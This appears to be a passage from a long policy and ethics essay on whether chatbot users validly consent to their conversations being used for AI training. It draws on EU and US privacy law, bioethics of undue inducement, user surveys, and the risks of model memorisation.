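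The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, thinks the balancing test would become a formality. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally prevail. Under the text that Cornelißen describes, a company could still lose the balancing test, but a regulator who ruled against it would have to explain why training was unjustified when the legislature had just named it as an acceptable use.

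The right to refuse may matter more to the tenant. EAIF (2026), which commented on the Commission's proposal, describes it as including a right to object that companies could not override. The governments' version refers instead to the existing right in Article 21, which noyb describes as an opt-out "in specific cases". Under Article 21, a person generally has to give grounds relating to her own situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling reasons. If the final law keeps only that right, companies will still decide whether to offer a free and unconditional switch.

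The exception for incidental health data would also fit chatbots poorly. A company that scrapes the web may well collect someone's diagnosis by accident, but a company that advertises help with test results, as OpenAI does in the United States, can hardly call those results incidental.

None of this was law in December 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

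### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and so no federal counterpart to Article 7(4). Its best-known health privacy law, HIPAA (1996), binds healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle records for them, so its protection depends on who holds the information. The pharmacy that sold the worker his blood test may have to keep the result confidential under HIPAA, but a consumer chatbot company generally doesn't, even if he typed in the same numbers. Someone without a doctor or insurance has few records that HIPAA protects.

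The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2024 it warned companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow AI training could count as one. The FTC uses this power to hold companies to their promises, so a company that has promised little is at little risk. The power might be relevant if OpenAI applied its November terms to health conversations that people had under its July promise.

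About twenty states go further with general privacy laws, most of which require a person's consent before a company processes certain sensitive data, such as a health diagnosis. The laws usually let a company use ordinary data for the purposes it has disclosed, so a sentence about training in the privacy policy may be enough.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes much closer to the European rule. A company needs opt-in consent to process health data for anything beyond providing what the consumer asked for, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Consumers can sue under the act, but not under Nevada's similar law. So in Seattle, the worker's leaving the switch untouched would probably not count as valid permission to train on his kidney results, as long as the company could still link them to him. Neither law helps the tenant, because her conversation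 isn't about health.

In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would protect both of them. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted works to train AI without express prior consent. Consent wouldn't count if a company made it a condition of a service and the use went beyond what the service reasonably needed. That is stricter than Article 7(4), which only tells courts to give the condition great weight, and the bill has no general exception for legitimate interests. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

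### Who pays for free answers

One objection is that somebody has to pay for the worker's answer. If he can refuse training, pay nothing and get the same service, the company bears the cost alone, which the GDPR doesn't require. The EDPB accepts that large platforms need not offer their services free and that businesses may set their own prices. A company could therefore comply by charging everyone, which might leave the worker, whose consent the rule was meant to protect, without an answer.

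Defenders of the European rule can reply that the companies already do what they supposedly can't afford. The companies exempt business customers from training by default, and ChatGPT and Claude let even non-paying users refuse without losing any of the service. The free opt-outs are the better evidence, because they cover people who bring in no subscription money. Business customers pay, so their exemption shows that companies can build good models without every conversation, but not that they can give answers away without getting anything back.

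But companies may be able to afford the opt-outs only because few people use them. A company that had to ask for an affirmative yes, as the GDPR requires for consent, would lose the conversations of everyone who ignored the question as well as everyone who objected. How much that would hurt depends on the company's size and on what it uses the data for. Training on the tenant's lease improves a later model, which the company then sells, but it doesn't pay for the computing that drafted her defence. Adverts or a daily limit for all free users would address an immediate shortage of money more directly.

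The objection is more convincing for a small company that offers free legal help in a language with little text online. Its users' conversations might be its only source for learning how local tenants describe their problems, and a few hundred refusals could leave it with too little data. It could truthfully tell the tenant that its chatbot would soon shut down without conversations like hers. A regulator would still have to take "utmost account" of the condition, but that phrase does not prohibit it.

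## The view that free help can be an undue inducement

A threat invalidates consent by making refusal worse. An offer doesn't change what happens if someone refuses, but some ethicists think it can still invalidate consent by making acceptance look better than it is. On this view, the warehouse worker may want an explanation of his kidney results so badly that he doesn't weigh what he gives away to get it. This worry is about how the prospect of free help affects his thinking, whereas the GDPR's tests are about what he would lose by refusing.

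### What an attractive offer might do

Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, treat undue influence as "corruption of judgment" and distinguish it from coercion. They find most incentives for research volunteers innocuous. The bioethicist Christine Grady was more worried, writing in a 2001 article quoted in *Compensation for cures* that large sums offered simply to entice people could "distort judgment and push people toward deception".

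Ruth Macklin, another bioethicist, had raised the problem of deception much earlier. Al and colleagues explain that she feared money would lead people to hide a medical condition that should keep them out of a trial, exposing them to a danger that other volunteers don't face. Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* describes a randomised survey experiment in which payment did lead people to lie about their eligibility, although larger payments didn't lead to more lying.

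The worker has the opposite incentive. He gets a better answer if he tells the truth about his drinking and painkillers, so free help encourages him to disclose more. The help isn't a reward for allowing training, since he would get the same answer with the setting off. But the setting is on by default, so what he discloses to get help is available for training too.

Al and colleagues think most writers have overlooked a different problem, which is that an offer may leave a person's view of the risks intact and still be irresistible to someone who doesn't want to take part. Their example is a man who distrusts the researchers but enrols because he can't turn down the money. They would count his participation as involuntary even if the trial were perfectly safe. To distinguish this from ordinary reluctance, they ask whether he would feel alienated from his decision if he looked back on how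 he made it. They suggest watching for regret and dropouts, and provisionally propose limiting incentives to 100 euros, not counting expenses and compensation for time.

The tenant who hates the idea of improving a chatbot that landlords use would be in that man's position if she had to allow training to get her draft. Under the current terms she doesn't have to, so her need for the draft doesn't pressure her into something she objects to. A company could still use the test by checking whether many people turned training off or deleted their conversations soon after a medical or legal emergency, which would suggest they hadn't really wanted to share those conversations.

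### Emanuel's four elements

In 2004 Ezekiel Emanuel set out what a charge of undue inducement has to establish:

1. Someone offers a person a good that she wants.
2. The good is excessive, so that she finds it irresistible.
3. The offer leads her to judge badly.
4. Her bad judgement exposes her to a serious risk of harm.

All four elements have to hold. Chi, Owino and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, report a version in which the third element is only that the person makes a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. That is much easier to meet. Ordinary wages meet it, since few people would go to work without them. Emanuel's stricter wording is better for deciding whether consent is valid.

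The argument depends mostly on the fourth element. Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* summarizes the position of Emanuel and his colleagues as an objection to inducement into unduly risky research, not to inducement itself. Emanuel therefore argues in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* that proper ethics review removes the problem, because an independent board has already excluded the trials that would satisfy the fourth element, so even a volunteer who judges badly will come to no serious harm.

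Boards sometimes approve dangerous trials by mistake. Al and colleagues report Emanuel's reply that such a board has failed at its job, and that calling the result undue inducement misplaces the blame.

The Kenyan study that Chi and colleagues examined poses a harder problem for him. Researchers injected healthy adults with malaria parasites, kept them in a guesthouse for up to 25 days, and then paid them a lump sum of about $20 for each day. Ethics and regulatory bodies had approved the payments, and volunteers had to pass a quiz about the study before joining. Some later feared that the injection had contained HIV, and others worried about their livelihoods or about children they had left at home. The research team hadn't anticipated these burdens, and a review board can't exclude harms that nobody has foreseen.

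The payment also affected how people behaved. The total depended on the length of the stay, so volunteers in one group urged each other to delay reporting symptoms. Some women accepted unwanted contraception because the study required it. Yet none of the 37 volunteers interviewed regretted taking part, and Chi and colleagues concluded that the payments weren't too high. They attributed some of the problems to the lump sum and suggested paying weekly.

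### Who would review a chatbot

No ethics board reviews conversation training, so Emanuel's conclusion doesn't apply to it, though his four elements do. The nearest thing in European law is a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The company that wants the data carries out this assessment itself, so it is the main judge of whether taking the data is safe. It has to consult the regulator only if it can't reduce the risk enough.

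The companies' other safeguard is filtering personal information out of the training data, though outsiders can't easily tell how much gets through. A regulator, or an independent auditor with access to the systems, could test the filters on realistic conversations and stop training when they failed. Either would then be doing much of what Emanuel expects of a review board.

Even a good reviewer would have less information than a trial's ethics board. The board knows before anyone enrols which drug the volunteers will take and how much blood the nurses will draw, but nobody knows what the tenant will type until she types it. A reviewer could approve training on conversations in general and still miss the one in which she mentions her brother.

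### What the payment experiments found

*Payment in challenge studies* reports a survey of 264 members of the British public, in which 71.6% agreed that large payments could impair the judgement of people who volunteer to be deliberately infected. In another survey, 75% of respondents thought that an offer of $500 could impair other people's judgement, but only 20% thought it would impair their own.

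Scott Halpern and colleagues tested the idea in 2004 by describing hypothetical trials to patients with high blood pressure, varying the risks and the payment, which ranged from $100 to $2,000. Higher payments made patients more willing to join but no less sensitive to the risks. Payment also had a stronger effect on wealthier patients than on poorer ones, the reverse of what critics of payment would predict.

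Hypothetical money may not tempt anyone, so in 2017 the team began offering real payments for joining two real trials. One compared ways of helping people stop smoking, and the other encouraged hospital patients to walk. The researchers randomly assigned each eligible patient to one of three offers. In the smoking trial, 21.8% of those offered nothing agreed to join, compared with 35.9% of those offered $200 and 47.1% of those offered $500. In the walking trial, the payments made no clear difference, with 45.4% agreeing for nothing, 48.1% for $100 and 43.0% for $300.

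Patients rated how risky they thought the trial was on a ten-point scale. If money makes people overlook danger, a high payment should recruit people who think a trial is risky almost as readily as those who think it's safe. The researchers found no sign of this among 654 people in the smoking trial and 642 in the walking trial. Larger payments also didn't have a disproportionate effect on people with lower incomes, or change how long patients spent on the risk sections of the consent form. This is the best evidence against the worry about undue inducement, but neither trial sounds very dangerous, so it can't show how people would respond to payment for taking a serious risk.

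Large payments may even make people more alert to risk. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments on people's interest in potentially risky studies, using an online national sample and another from a city in the northeastern United States. Higher payments made people more willing to take part, but also made them think the study riskier and spend longer looking at information about its risks, apparently because they took high payment as a sign of danger.

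The worker gets no such warning from a free chatbot, because nobody has offered him a suspiciously large sum. He gets free help, as he does from a search engine, and the answer comes with no mention of the harm he might suffer later. The protective effect in these experiments may therefore be missing where he needs it.

In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects. Before deciding, students could choose a video giving reasons for or against eating them. The higher payment raised the share choosing the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%, so it biased students toward information that favored accepting.

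The higher payment didn't make the students' decisions worse, though. After they had decided, they had to look at, touch and smell the insects, and then name the lowest price at which they would eat them. Someone who had agreed to $30 and now wanted $45 had made a mistake worth $15. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes of this kind, and just under a tenth at $30. When Ambuehl corrected for the possibility that the payments or videos had shifted the students' prices, the higher payment did increase losses, but it increased gains too. He found no case for allowing the transaction at the low payment and forbidding it at the high one. A second experiment, in which 406 people accepted between €20 and €80 for the risk of losing €100, gave the same result.

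Ambuehl also argues that biased reading can be rational. The more a person stands to gain by accepting, the more he would lose by mistakenly refusing, so it makes sense for him to look for reasons to accept. The worker has a similar reason to read the answer about his kidneys before the privacy settings, so putting off the settings doesn't prove that the offer has damaged his judgement.

In all these experiments, the researchers showed people the risks, or at least offered to, and then measured whether money distracted them. The experiments are of limited use here because people whose conversations are used for AI training rarely get that chance to weigh the risks against the benefit.

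### Whether scarcity clouds judgement by itself

Money worries may already be straining the tenant's judgement before she opens the chatbot. *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), by Anandi Mani, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, reports two studies that support this. The researchers asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to think about how they would pay for a car repair, then tested their reasoning and attention. Poorer shoppers did worse after thinking about a $1,500 repair than about a $150 one, while richer shoppers did about equally well in both cases. The researchers also tested the same sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, before and after the harvest. The farmers scored lower before it, when they were short of money.

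Later work makes this harder to rely on. In 2021 Michael O'Donnell and colleagues published in *PNAS* the results of rerunning 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity, drawn from papers that cite a founding article in the field. Some findings held up well and others failed. The team gave no overall success rate because the studies covered subjects as different as pain and materialism. Most of the studies prompted people to feel short of something for a few minutes, which is very different from facing eviction. The results are a reason to distrust sweeping claims about how poor people think, but they don't show how a real emergency affects the tenant.

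Mantzari, Vogt and Marteau (2014), in *Does incentivising pill-taking ‘crowd out’ risk-information processing?*, come closer to her situation. In their online experiment, larger offers for taking a pill generally led people to spend more time on information about its risks, much as Cryder and colleagues found. The effect disappeared when people had to do another mental task at the same time. In that condition, the people offered £1,000 spent the least time on the information, but they processed it no worse.

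Even if the tenant's deadline impairs her judgement, Emanuel's third element isn't met, because the company's offer didn't cause the impairment. If the impairment made her consent to training invalid, it would equally undermine her consent to a repayment plan with the landlord, which she may badly need to make. The company can allow for the strain without deciding whether she is competent. It can leave training off while she is working on her defence and ask her about it when the case is over, as Chokshi and colleagues suggest researchers do with the parents of sick children.

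### When the inducement is care

Free advice is more like the care that some trials provide than like cash, since people can do without a bonus more easily than without medical help. Some of these trials offer ancillary care, meaning treatment that participants need but the science doesn't require. *‘Guidance should have been there 15 years ago’*, by Kapumba and colleagues, draws on interviews about ancillary care with 45 people in Malawi, including researchers, ethics committee members, health officials and participants.

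The care could be generous. One vaccine trial treated the infants it had enrolled, and their parents and siblings, when they fell ill. A fieldworker described mothers who wanted their children to see a clinician without waiting in the long hospital queue. Some mothers came to enrol because friends had told them about the care. *You would not be in a hurry to go back home*, a study of people with HIV in Kampala, Uganda, found that willingness to join treatment trials was strongly associated with payment and with the belief that participants had a special status.

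Some of the Malawian researchers left ancillary care out of the consent form and their explanation of the study to avoid swaying people. One principal investigator said that such care could be "a bit coercive", so the team provided it later. This is an odd remedy, because it keeps relevant information from people in order to protect their consent, and it can't work for long where participants talk to their neighbours.

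Chatbot companies, by contrast, advertise the help, as they must for anyone to use it, and leave the choice about training to a setting. The Malawian participants at least knew they were joining a study, though most couldn't tell which parts of their care belonged to it. They also denied that the prospect of care could force or unduly influence them.

Their denial isn't conclusive, since people may be slow to notice their own bad judgement. But it is hard to see what was bad about the mothers' judgement. A mother who enrols her child in a safe study so that a clinician will see him promptly has weighed her options sensibly. So has the worker who types in his blood results because he can't pay a doctor. People in scarcity have good reasons to value free care highly, and wanting it strongly isn't evidence that they have misjudged it.

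### Payment for iris scans

Two authorities have applied the idea of inducement directly to personal data. World, formerly Worldcoin, gives people digital proof that they are human. To get it, they look into a metal sphere that scans their irises, and in many countries they received cryptocurrency for doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind the project.

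In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the company to stop paying people for scans. Brazilian law requires consent to the use of sensitive data to be free, informed and specific. The authority reasoned that payment could interfere with free choice, particularly for people who were vulnerable or short of money. It also took into account that people couldn't have their biometric data deleted or undo the effects of their consent. The company appealed, and the authority rejected the appeal the following month.

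In 2023, many Kenyans queued to have their irises scanned by Worldcoin in exchange for cryptocurrency tokens worth about $50. Kenya's High Court ruled against the project in May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group. The court held that the company behind it hadn't carried out an adequate data protection impact assessment and had used cryptocurrency to induce consent. It ordered the company to delete the Kenyan data within seven days, supervised by the country's data commissioner.

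Both rulings go further than Emanuel would, because neither authority had to find that people misjudged a serious risk. The ANPD required only that money might sway someone who needed it, a standard that would also rule out many ordinary jobs. The rulings are easier to defend on narrower grounds. People can't change their irises if someone steals the scan, the payment was a reward for handing over the data, and in Kenya the assessment that might have shown the risk to be acceptable was inadequate.

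Training on conversations shares some of these features. Deleting a chat doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it, and no outside board has checked the risk. But the worker can get his answer without handing over his data for training, whereas nobody could collect the tokens without being scanned.

Free subscriptions fall somewhere between the two cases. In late October 2025 Google and the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio began giving Jio customers 18 months of a paid Gemini plan, starting with people aged 18 to 25. From 4 November OpenAI offered users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its cheaper paid plans. These offers don't change the usual data terms, so a student in Chennai can turn training off and keep her free plan, although with Gemini she gives up her saved chats.

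These offers are not made in exchange for consent to training, but they remove the limits that would otherwise make a student ration her questions, so over 18 months she is likely to tell the chatbot much more about herself. If she never looks at the setting, the company gets a long record of her life in return for the subscription, without either of them having stated that exchange. She is also unlikely to face scarcity in the sense that matters here, since a better chatbot is a convenience for most students.

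### Whether free advice meets the four elements

Free advice plainly meets Emanuel's first element. Whether it is excessive depends on what "excessive" means. A clear explanation of a dangerous test result is close to irresistible for someone with no doctor, but it isn't more than he needs. Ambuehl points out that an offer genuinely too good to refuse can't be an undue inducement. An inducement is undue only if it leads someone to accept something he would turn down if he were thinking clearly. The worker, thinking clearly, would still ask about his kidneys. He might turn training off, but he could do that and still get the answer.

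The claim that the offer leads to poor judgement is therefore the weakest part of the charge. The experiments give little reason to think that attractive offers make people discount risks they know about. They don't settle whether an urgent need keeps people from looking for risks that nobody has shown them. If the worker never learns that training takes place, his problem is a lack of information.

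The risk depends on the conversation. Research ethicists count a loss of privacy as a burden on participants, but they haven't agreed on how much harm is too much. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings*, list proposals ranging from no upper limit to the risks that firefighters take. Training on most health questions carries far less risk than any of these proposals would allow, especially once the company has removed names. *Ethics of Buying DNA* argues, in discussing the sale of genetic data, that worries about undue inducement presuppose more than a trivial risk. A wrong answer about his painkillers is probably a greater danger to the worker, but that risk would be the same with training off.

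A few conversations are different because exposure through training, though perhaps unlikely, would do serious harm. The tenant could lose her home if her admission about her brother reached the landlord with her name attached. A woman without immigration papers who describes a violent partner could lose far more. Both have strong reasons to tell a chatbot everything. If a company made training a condition of its help, some people like them would accept a risk that they would have refused with a week to think about it, and all four elements of undue inducement could then be present. If they have a free and visible way to refuse training, the offer of help gives them no reason to take that risk.

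## The view that consent fails because users do not understand the terms

People who use ChatGPT or Claude can refuse training without losing anything, but this helps only those who know they can. Some critics therefore think that arguments about pressure and temptation miss the ordinary problem with consent to conversation training, which is that most users don't understand what they have supposedly agreed to. On this view, nobody threatened the warehouse worker or lured him into a bad bargain, but he can't have waived a right by leaving the training setting unchanged, because he didn't know it existed.

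Critics argue that users with nowhere else to turn are even less likely to understand the terms, because a man who has just read that his kidneys may be failing won't open a settings menu before asking what to do. There is good evidence that users know little about training, but much weaker evidence that being in need makes people know less about it than others do.

### What users know about training

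Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least once a month. Only 61 of them (28.9%) had known before the survey that they could opt out of training, and only 15 (7.1%) had done so. Millum and Bromwich's fairly undemanding standard for consent requires that a person know how to refuse. By that standard, leaving the setting alone could count as consent only for the roughly one in five who knew they could opt out and didn't.

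Users were much more aware of training itself. In the survey, 75.8% had already heard that a company might train its models on people's chats, and 73.9% were only slightly concerned about it or not at all. It worried people the least of the survey's ten privacy scenarios. Malki and colleagues suspect that many participants were thinking of app improvement in general and did not know that a model can retain pieces of its training data.

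In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly, a larger sample than Malki and colleagues had. They reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) that most didn't know that companies could use their data for training, or that they could opt out. Malki and colleagues had a similar result for the opt-out but found more awareness of training, perhaps because they described the practice before asking whether people had heard of it, which makes it easy to say yes.

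Both surveys recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel of people paid to answer questionnaires. More than 70% of Malki and colleagues' participants had a university education. The odds of knowing about training were about one-fifth as high for participants who had finished only high school as for those with a bachelor's degree. If this holds more widely, the worker and others with little money probably know less than these surveys suggest.

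The law professor Theodore Christakis (2026) gives a more alarming figure than any of these in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, where he writes that 76% of the participants in a study lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. He credits this to Malki and colleagues in one footnote and to Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) in another. The figure comes from the abstract of the paper by Ive and colleagues, *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*. They studied 41 people, mostly students and staff from university computing circles, who chatted with a purpose-built chatbot about subjects such as their pets and then answered five questions about privacy.

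In Malki and colleagues' data, the result that matches 76% is about behavior. About 32% of people took no steps to protect their privacy when using chatbots, and another 44% took only limited ones. People can understand a risk and still do little about it, so the figure is poor evidence of ignorance. The study's closest figure on awareness suggests the opposite, since 75.8% had heard of training. Christakis himself says that no large, nationally representative study has measured what users believe happens to their conversations.

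### What happens when people see the switch

None of the three main companies appears to publish the share of users who opt out of training, so the 7.1% in Malki and colleagues' survey is one of the few estimates. It is based on 15 people's reports of their own settings. People who used chatbots for work were considerably more likely to have opted out, which suggests that those who opt out are often protecting an employer's documents rather than their own medical history.

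In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) asked ten computer science students to do ordinary tasks in a copy of ChatGPT's interface, such as searching a lease or drafting an email. The students worked with documents full of invented personal details and weren't told that the study was about privacy. In the first session, the switch that controls training on users' chats was in the settings, as in the real product. None of the students looked for it, and eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy.

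In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing something sensitive. It listed the details it had found, offered to disguise them, and included a shortcut to the training switch. Four students then opted out, and five left training on. One of those five had said she would opt out but changed her mind after reading the description of the setting, which followed ChatGPT's own wording. The remaining student hardly used the chatbot.

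A sample of ten computing students with nothing personal at stake can't show how many people would refuse. But four of them refused once somebody showed them a choice they had ignored in the first session, so their earlier silence was not agreement. They knew as much about computers in the first session as they did later, and they decided differently because the switch was in front of them.

Consumer Reports' *A.I. Chatbots* (2024) describes an older survey, a November 2023 poll of 2,070 American adults, that asked directly about training. Respondents were told that companies can collect the health information people give to chatbots, then asked which uses of it were acceptable. Only 29% accepted using it to train a program, and 45% said that the companies should never store it. Among the 429 who had used a chatbot for health in the previous six months, 41% accepted training. These users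 had the most to gain from better medical answers, yet most of them did not endorse a use that an opt-out default assumes they accept.

This is hard to reconcile with the small share who opt out, or with how little Malki and colleagues' participants worried about training. The American poll asked specifically about health information, while the British survey asked about chats in general, and opinions may have changed in the nearly three years since, as people grew more familiar with chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to the American result. In its survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% considered chat data sensitive or highly sensitive, and users were generally unwilling to share emails or search histories for better features.

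On Millum and Bromwich's account, consent is something a person does, so a prediction that she would consent is not consent. A company could cite the British result to argue that most users would say yes if asked, and that may well be true, but on this account the company would still have to ask each of them. Similarly, a surgeon who knows that nine in ten patients agree to an operation still has to ask every patient.

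### People who turned to a chatbot for therapy

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence about people in a situation like the worker's. It reports interviews from August and September 2024 with 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Ten described professional care as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. Thirteen said they never read privacy policies, and 17 had only vague ideas about how companies stored or used what they wrote.

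Seven of the 21 believed that HIPAA or similar health privacy rules protected their conversations. One was a college student with a part-time job who had wanted a counsellor but couldn't afford one. Therapists had always given her a document promising confidentiality, and she assumed that ChatGPT's terms included the same promise. She said that when she turned to the chatbot, she was thinking, "What can I do right now? How can I help myself right now?"

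She needed help, had no acceptable alternative, didn't read the terms and was wrong about them, just as the critics describe. But Kwesi and colleagues didn't compare people who could get care with people who couldn't, so their interviews can't show that need caused the misunderstanding. The computing students had no urgent need and didn't look for the setting either. Most chatbot users, rich or poor, seem not to understand the terms. Lack of access to care mainly raises the stakes, because someone with no counsellor tells the chatbot what she would have told the counsellor.

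Eleven of the 21 took no steps to protect their privacy, for reasons that sometimes overlapped. Seven of them saw that sharing might harm them but thought the relief was worth it. Their choice was partly informed, but ChatGPT users can refuse training and still get that relief, so anyone who thinks she must allow training in exchange for help has misunderstood the terms. Five were resigned, including one man who said he couldn't stop it anyway. Such people resemble Colburn's bank manager, who opens the safe because she wrongly believes the robber's gun is loaded.

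Five of the eleven shared freely partly because they hoped it would help others. One woman wanted her conversations to improve AI so that other people wouldn't go through what she had. If she also knows roughly what training involves, her consent is about as good as consent to training can be. A company that asked for permission would find people like her, and it wouldn't need to count the resigned man as consenting too.

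### The therapeutic misconception

In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues used the term "therapeutic misconception" for a related mistake, the belief of some research participants that a study is designed around their own care. A patient may think, for instance, that his doctor chose his drug because it suits him, when the study assigned it by chance. The 91.2% of Chinese trial participants who took their trial for standard treatment are an example.

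The student who expected a therapist's confidentiality made a similar mistake. She assumed that an arrangement with two purposes served only hers, and that a clinic's rules applied to it. Kwesi and colleagues think the chatbots' sympathetic tone contributes to this mistake, because participants took it as a sign that somebody was accountable. One man expected chatbots to follow the same privacy laws as a counsellor because he was giving them the same kind of information. A user who only partly remembers OpenAI's promise about health conversations, which the company narrowed during 2026, has another reason to be confused.

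The comparison fails in one important respect, because research can change the treatment a trial participant gets, while training doesn't change the answer the worker gets. A participant may receive a placebo or have extra biopsies, so if he misunderstands the purpose of the study, he also misjudges how good his care will be. The worker is right if he believes that the explanation of his kidney results was written to help him. His mistake is about what happens to his words afterwards and who may see them, which is usually less dangerous than being wrong about a cancer drug.

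This misunderstanding may also be easier to correct. Trial participants often hold on to the misconception after a doctor has explained the study, partly because they badly want it to be a treatment. The worker has no such need to believe that no company will train on his conversation. Most chatbot users have never seen the information while paying attention. The four students who opted out did so after reading a few lines. The mistaken belief about HIPAA is probably harder to correct, since people carry it over from real clinics.

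### What a user would need to know

Users don't need to know how a model works to consent to training, but some consequences of how it works matter to them. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text and then adjusting its internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. If a company trains on the tenant's chat, the chat has a tiny influence on billions of numbers that every other text has influenced too. The model doesn't store a copy that somebody can look up later.

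Sometimes, however, a model memorises passages from its training data and can reproduce them. An attacker can have the model generate a lot of text and then pick out the passages it predicts unusually well, a sign that they were in the training data. Malki and colleagues review this research and cite a team that recovered people's names, addresses and social media profiles from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They also cite evidence that larger models memorise a greater share of their training data, and that text containing special characters, such as the @ in an email address, is more likely to leak.

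GPT-2 learned from web pages, and nobody outside the companies knows how often a current chatbot could be made to repeat a private conversation. There is at least one precedent involving messages. Nezhad and colleagues describe Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot trained on conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk, which was accused of revealing people's addresses and bank accounts. Christakis recommends that companies publish what they do to stop models from repeating training text and how much risk remains. Without those figures, users can't be told the odds, though a company could honestly tell them that the risk for any one conversation is probably small but not zero.

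Many developers reduce the risk by stripping identifying information from their training data, according to the technology newsletter Big Technology, which considers this risky to rely on given the volume of data. Filters work best on details with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The tenant's account of her brother, the lease and the date he moved in has no such form. Her landlord would recognise it even with every name removed, though a stranger would learn almost nothing from it. Malki and colleagues also doubt that current technical safeguards can cope with how varied and context-dependent people's disclosures are.

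People may also be less careful when they know a filter exists. Nezhad and colleagues designed their panel to ignore financial and health details. Four students noticed such details, or realised the panel might have missed something, but did nothing. Only one student went looking for what it had missed. Another left training on because the panel had already removed most of the important information. A company that advertises its filtering should therefore also say what gets through.

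The company could explain all this in a few sentences beside the switch. It would tell users that it may train on the conversation and that people may read it, that the answer will be the same if they refuse, that filtering removes names better than it removes stories, and that the company can't take a conversation out of a model after training. This is roughly what the Belmont commission's reasonable volunteer would want to know, and it is far shorter than a privacy policy, which one of Kwesi and colleagues' participants described as usually 18 pages long.

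### Why refusing later does not undo training

Of those sentences, the one about undoing training would surprise the most people. Malki and colleagues showed participants an opt-out setting and asked what it would do. 54% answered correctly that it would stop future training but not remove what the model had already learned. 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from them, and 10% thought it would have no effect. Over 40% expected that deleting their chats would remove the learned patterns immediately or within days.

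Companies cannot currently offer to remove conversations from a trained model. The reliable method is to train the model again from scratch without the conversation, which nobody could afford to do for each request. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to make a trained model forget particular data. Malki and colleagues report that it performs questionably on models trained on vast amounts of text, and that no company had put it into widespread use. Some methods also assume that private information comes in separable pieces, but in a long conversation about an eviction it doesn't.

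This weakens the right to withdraw, a standard protection in research ethics. A trial participant who withdraws can't erase what the researchers may already have learned from him, but he can stop taking the drug, which ends the main burden on him. The tenant's main burden is the risk that her story will be exposed. Switching training off after her hearing stops her from contributing more, but it doesn't change a model that has already learned from her story.

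People validly consent to many things they can't reverse, including most surgery, so irreversibility doesn't make consent to training impossible. The problem is agreeing to something irreversible while believing it is reversible. Someone who thinks she can always take her conversation back has less reason to think hard before sharing it, and about a third of Malki and colleagues' participants appear to have held that belief.

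A company could also make more of the belief true. Deleting a conversation works completely before training starts, but the tenant doesn't know when that will be. If the company promised to wait 90 days and told her the date, she could finish her case, calm down and then decide. This would help her more than a better explanation of machine learning, and the company would only have to train on the conversation later.

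### The comparison with consent forms

Defenders of the companies can fairly ask why chatbots should meet a standard that hospitals don't. The survey of Chinese trial participants found that 80% wrongly believed drugs in trials would not cause severe side effects. In another survey that Liu and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 60% of 81 cancer patients who were not in trials knew that participants have a right to withdraw. The argument is that if consent to an experimental cancer drug is valid despite that much confusion, consent to training on a chat about painkillers should be valid too.

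One answer is that the Chinese patients' consent may not have been valid. Liu and colleagues present these results as failings to correct, and nobody cites them as evidence that 60% is good enough. Each patient had also talked to a doctor about joining a study, however badly they understood it, whereas most people in the two British surveys didn't know there was anything to accept or refuse. The trials also had ethics committees, which can protect patients who understand very little.

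Low risk is a better argument, because it makes sense to require less understanding when little can go wrong. We don't expect to be told the dangers before we lend somebody a pen. Training on a question about holiday plans, or even on the worker's blood results once his name is removed, is probably closer to lending a pen than to joining a drug trial. For conversations like these, a short notice should be enough, and users needn't understand memorisation for their consent to be valid.

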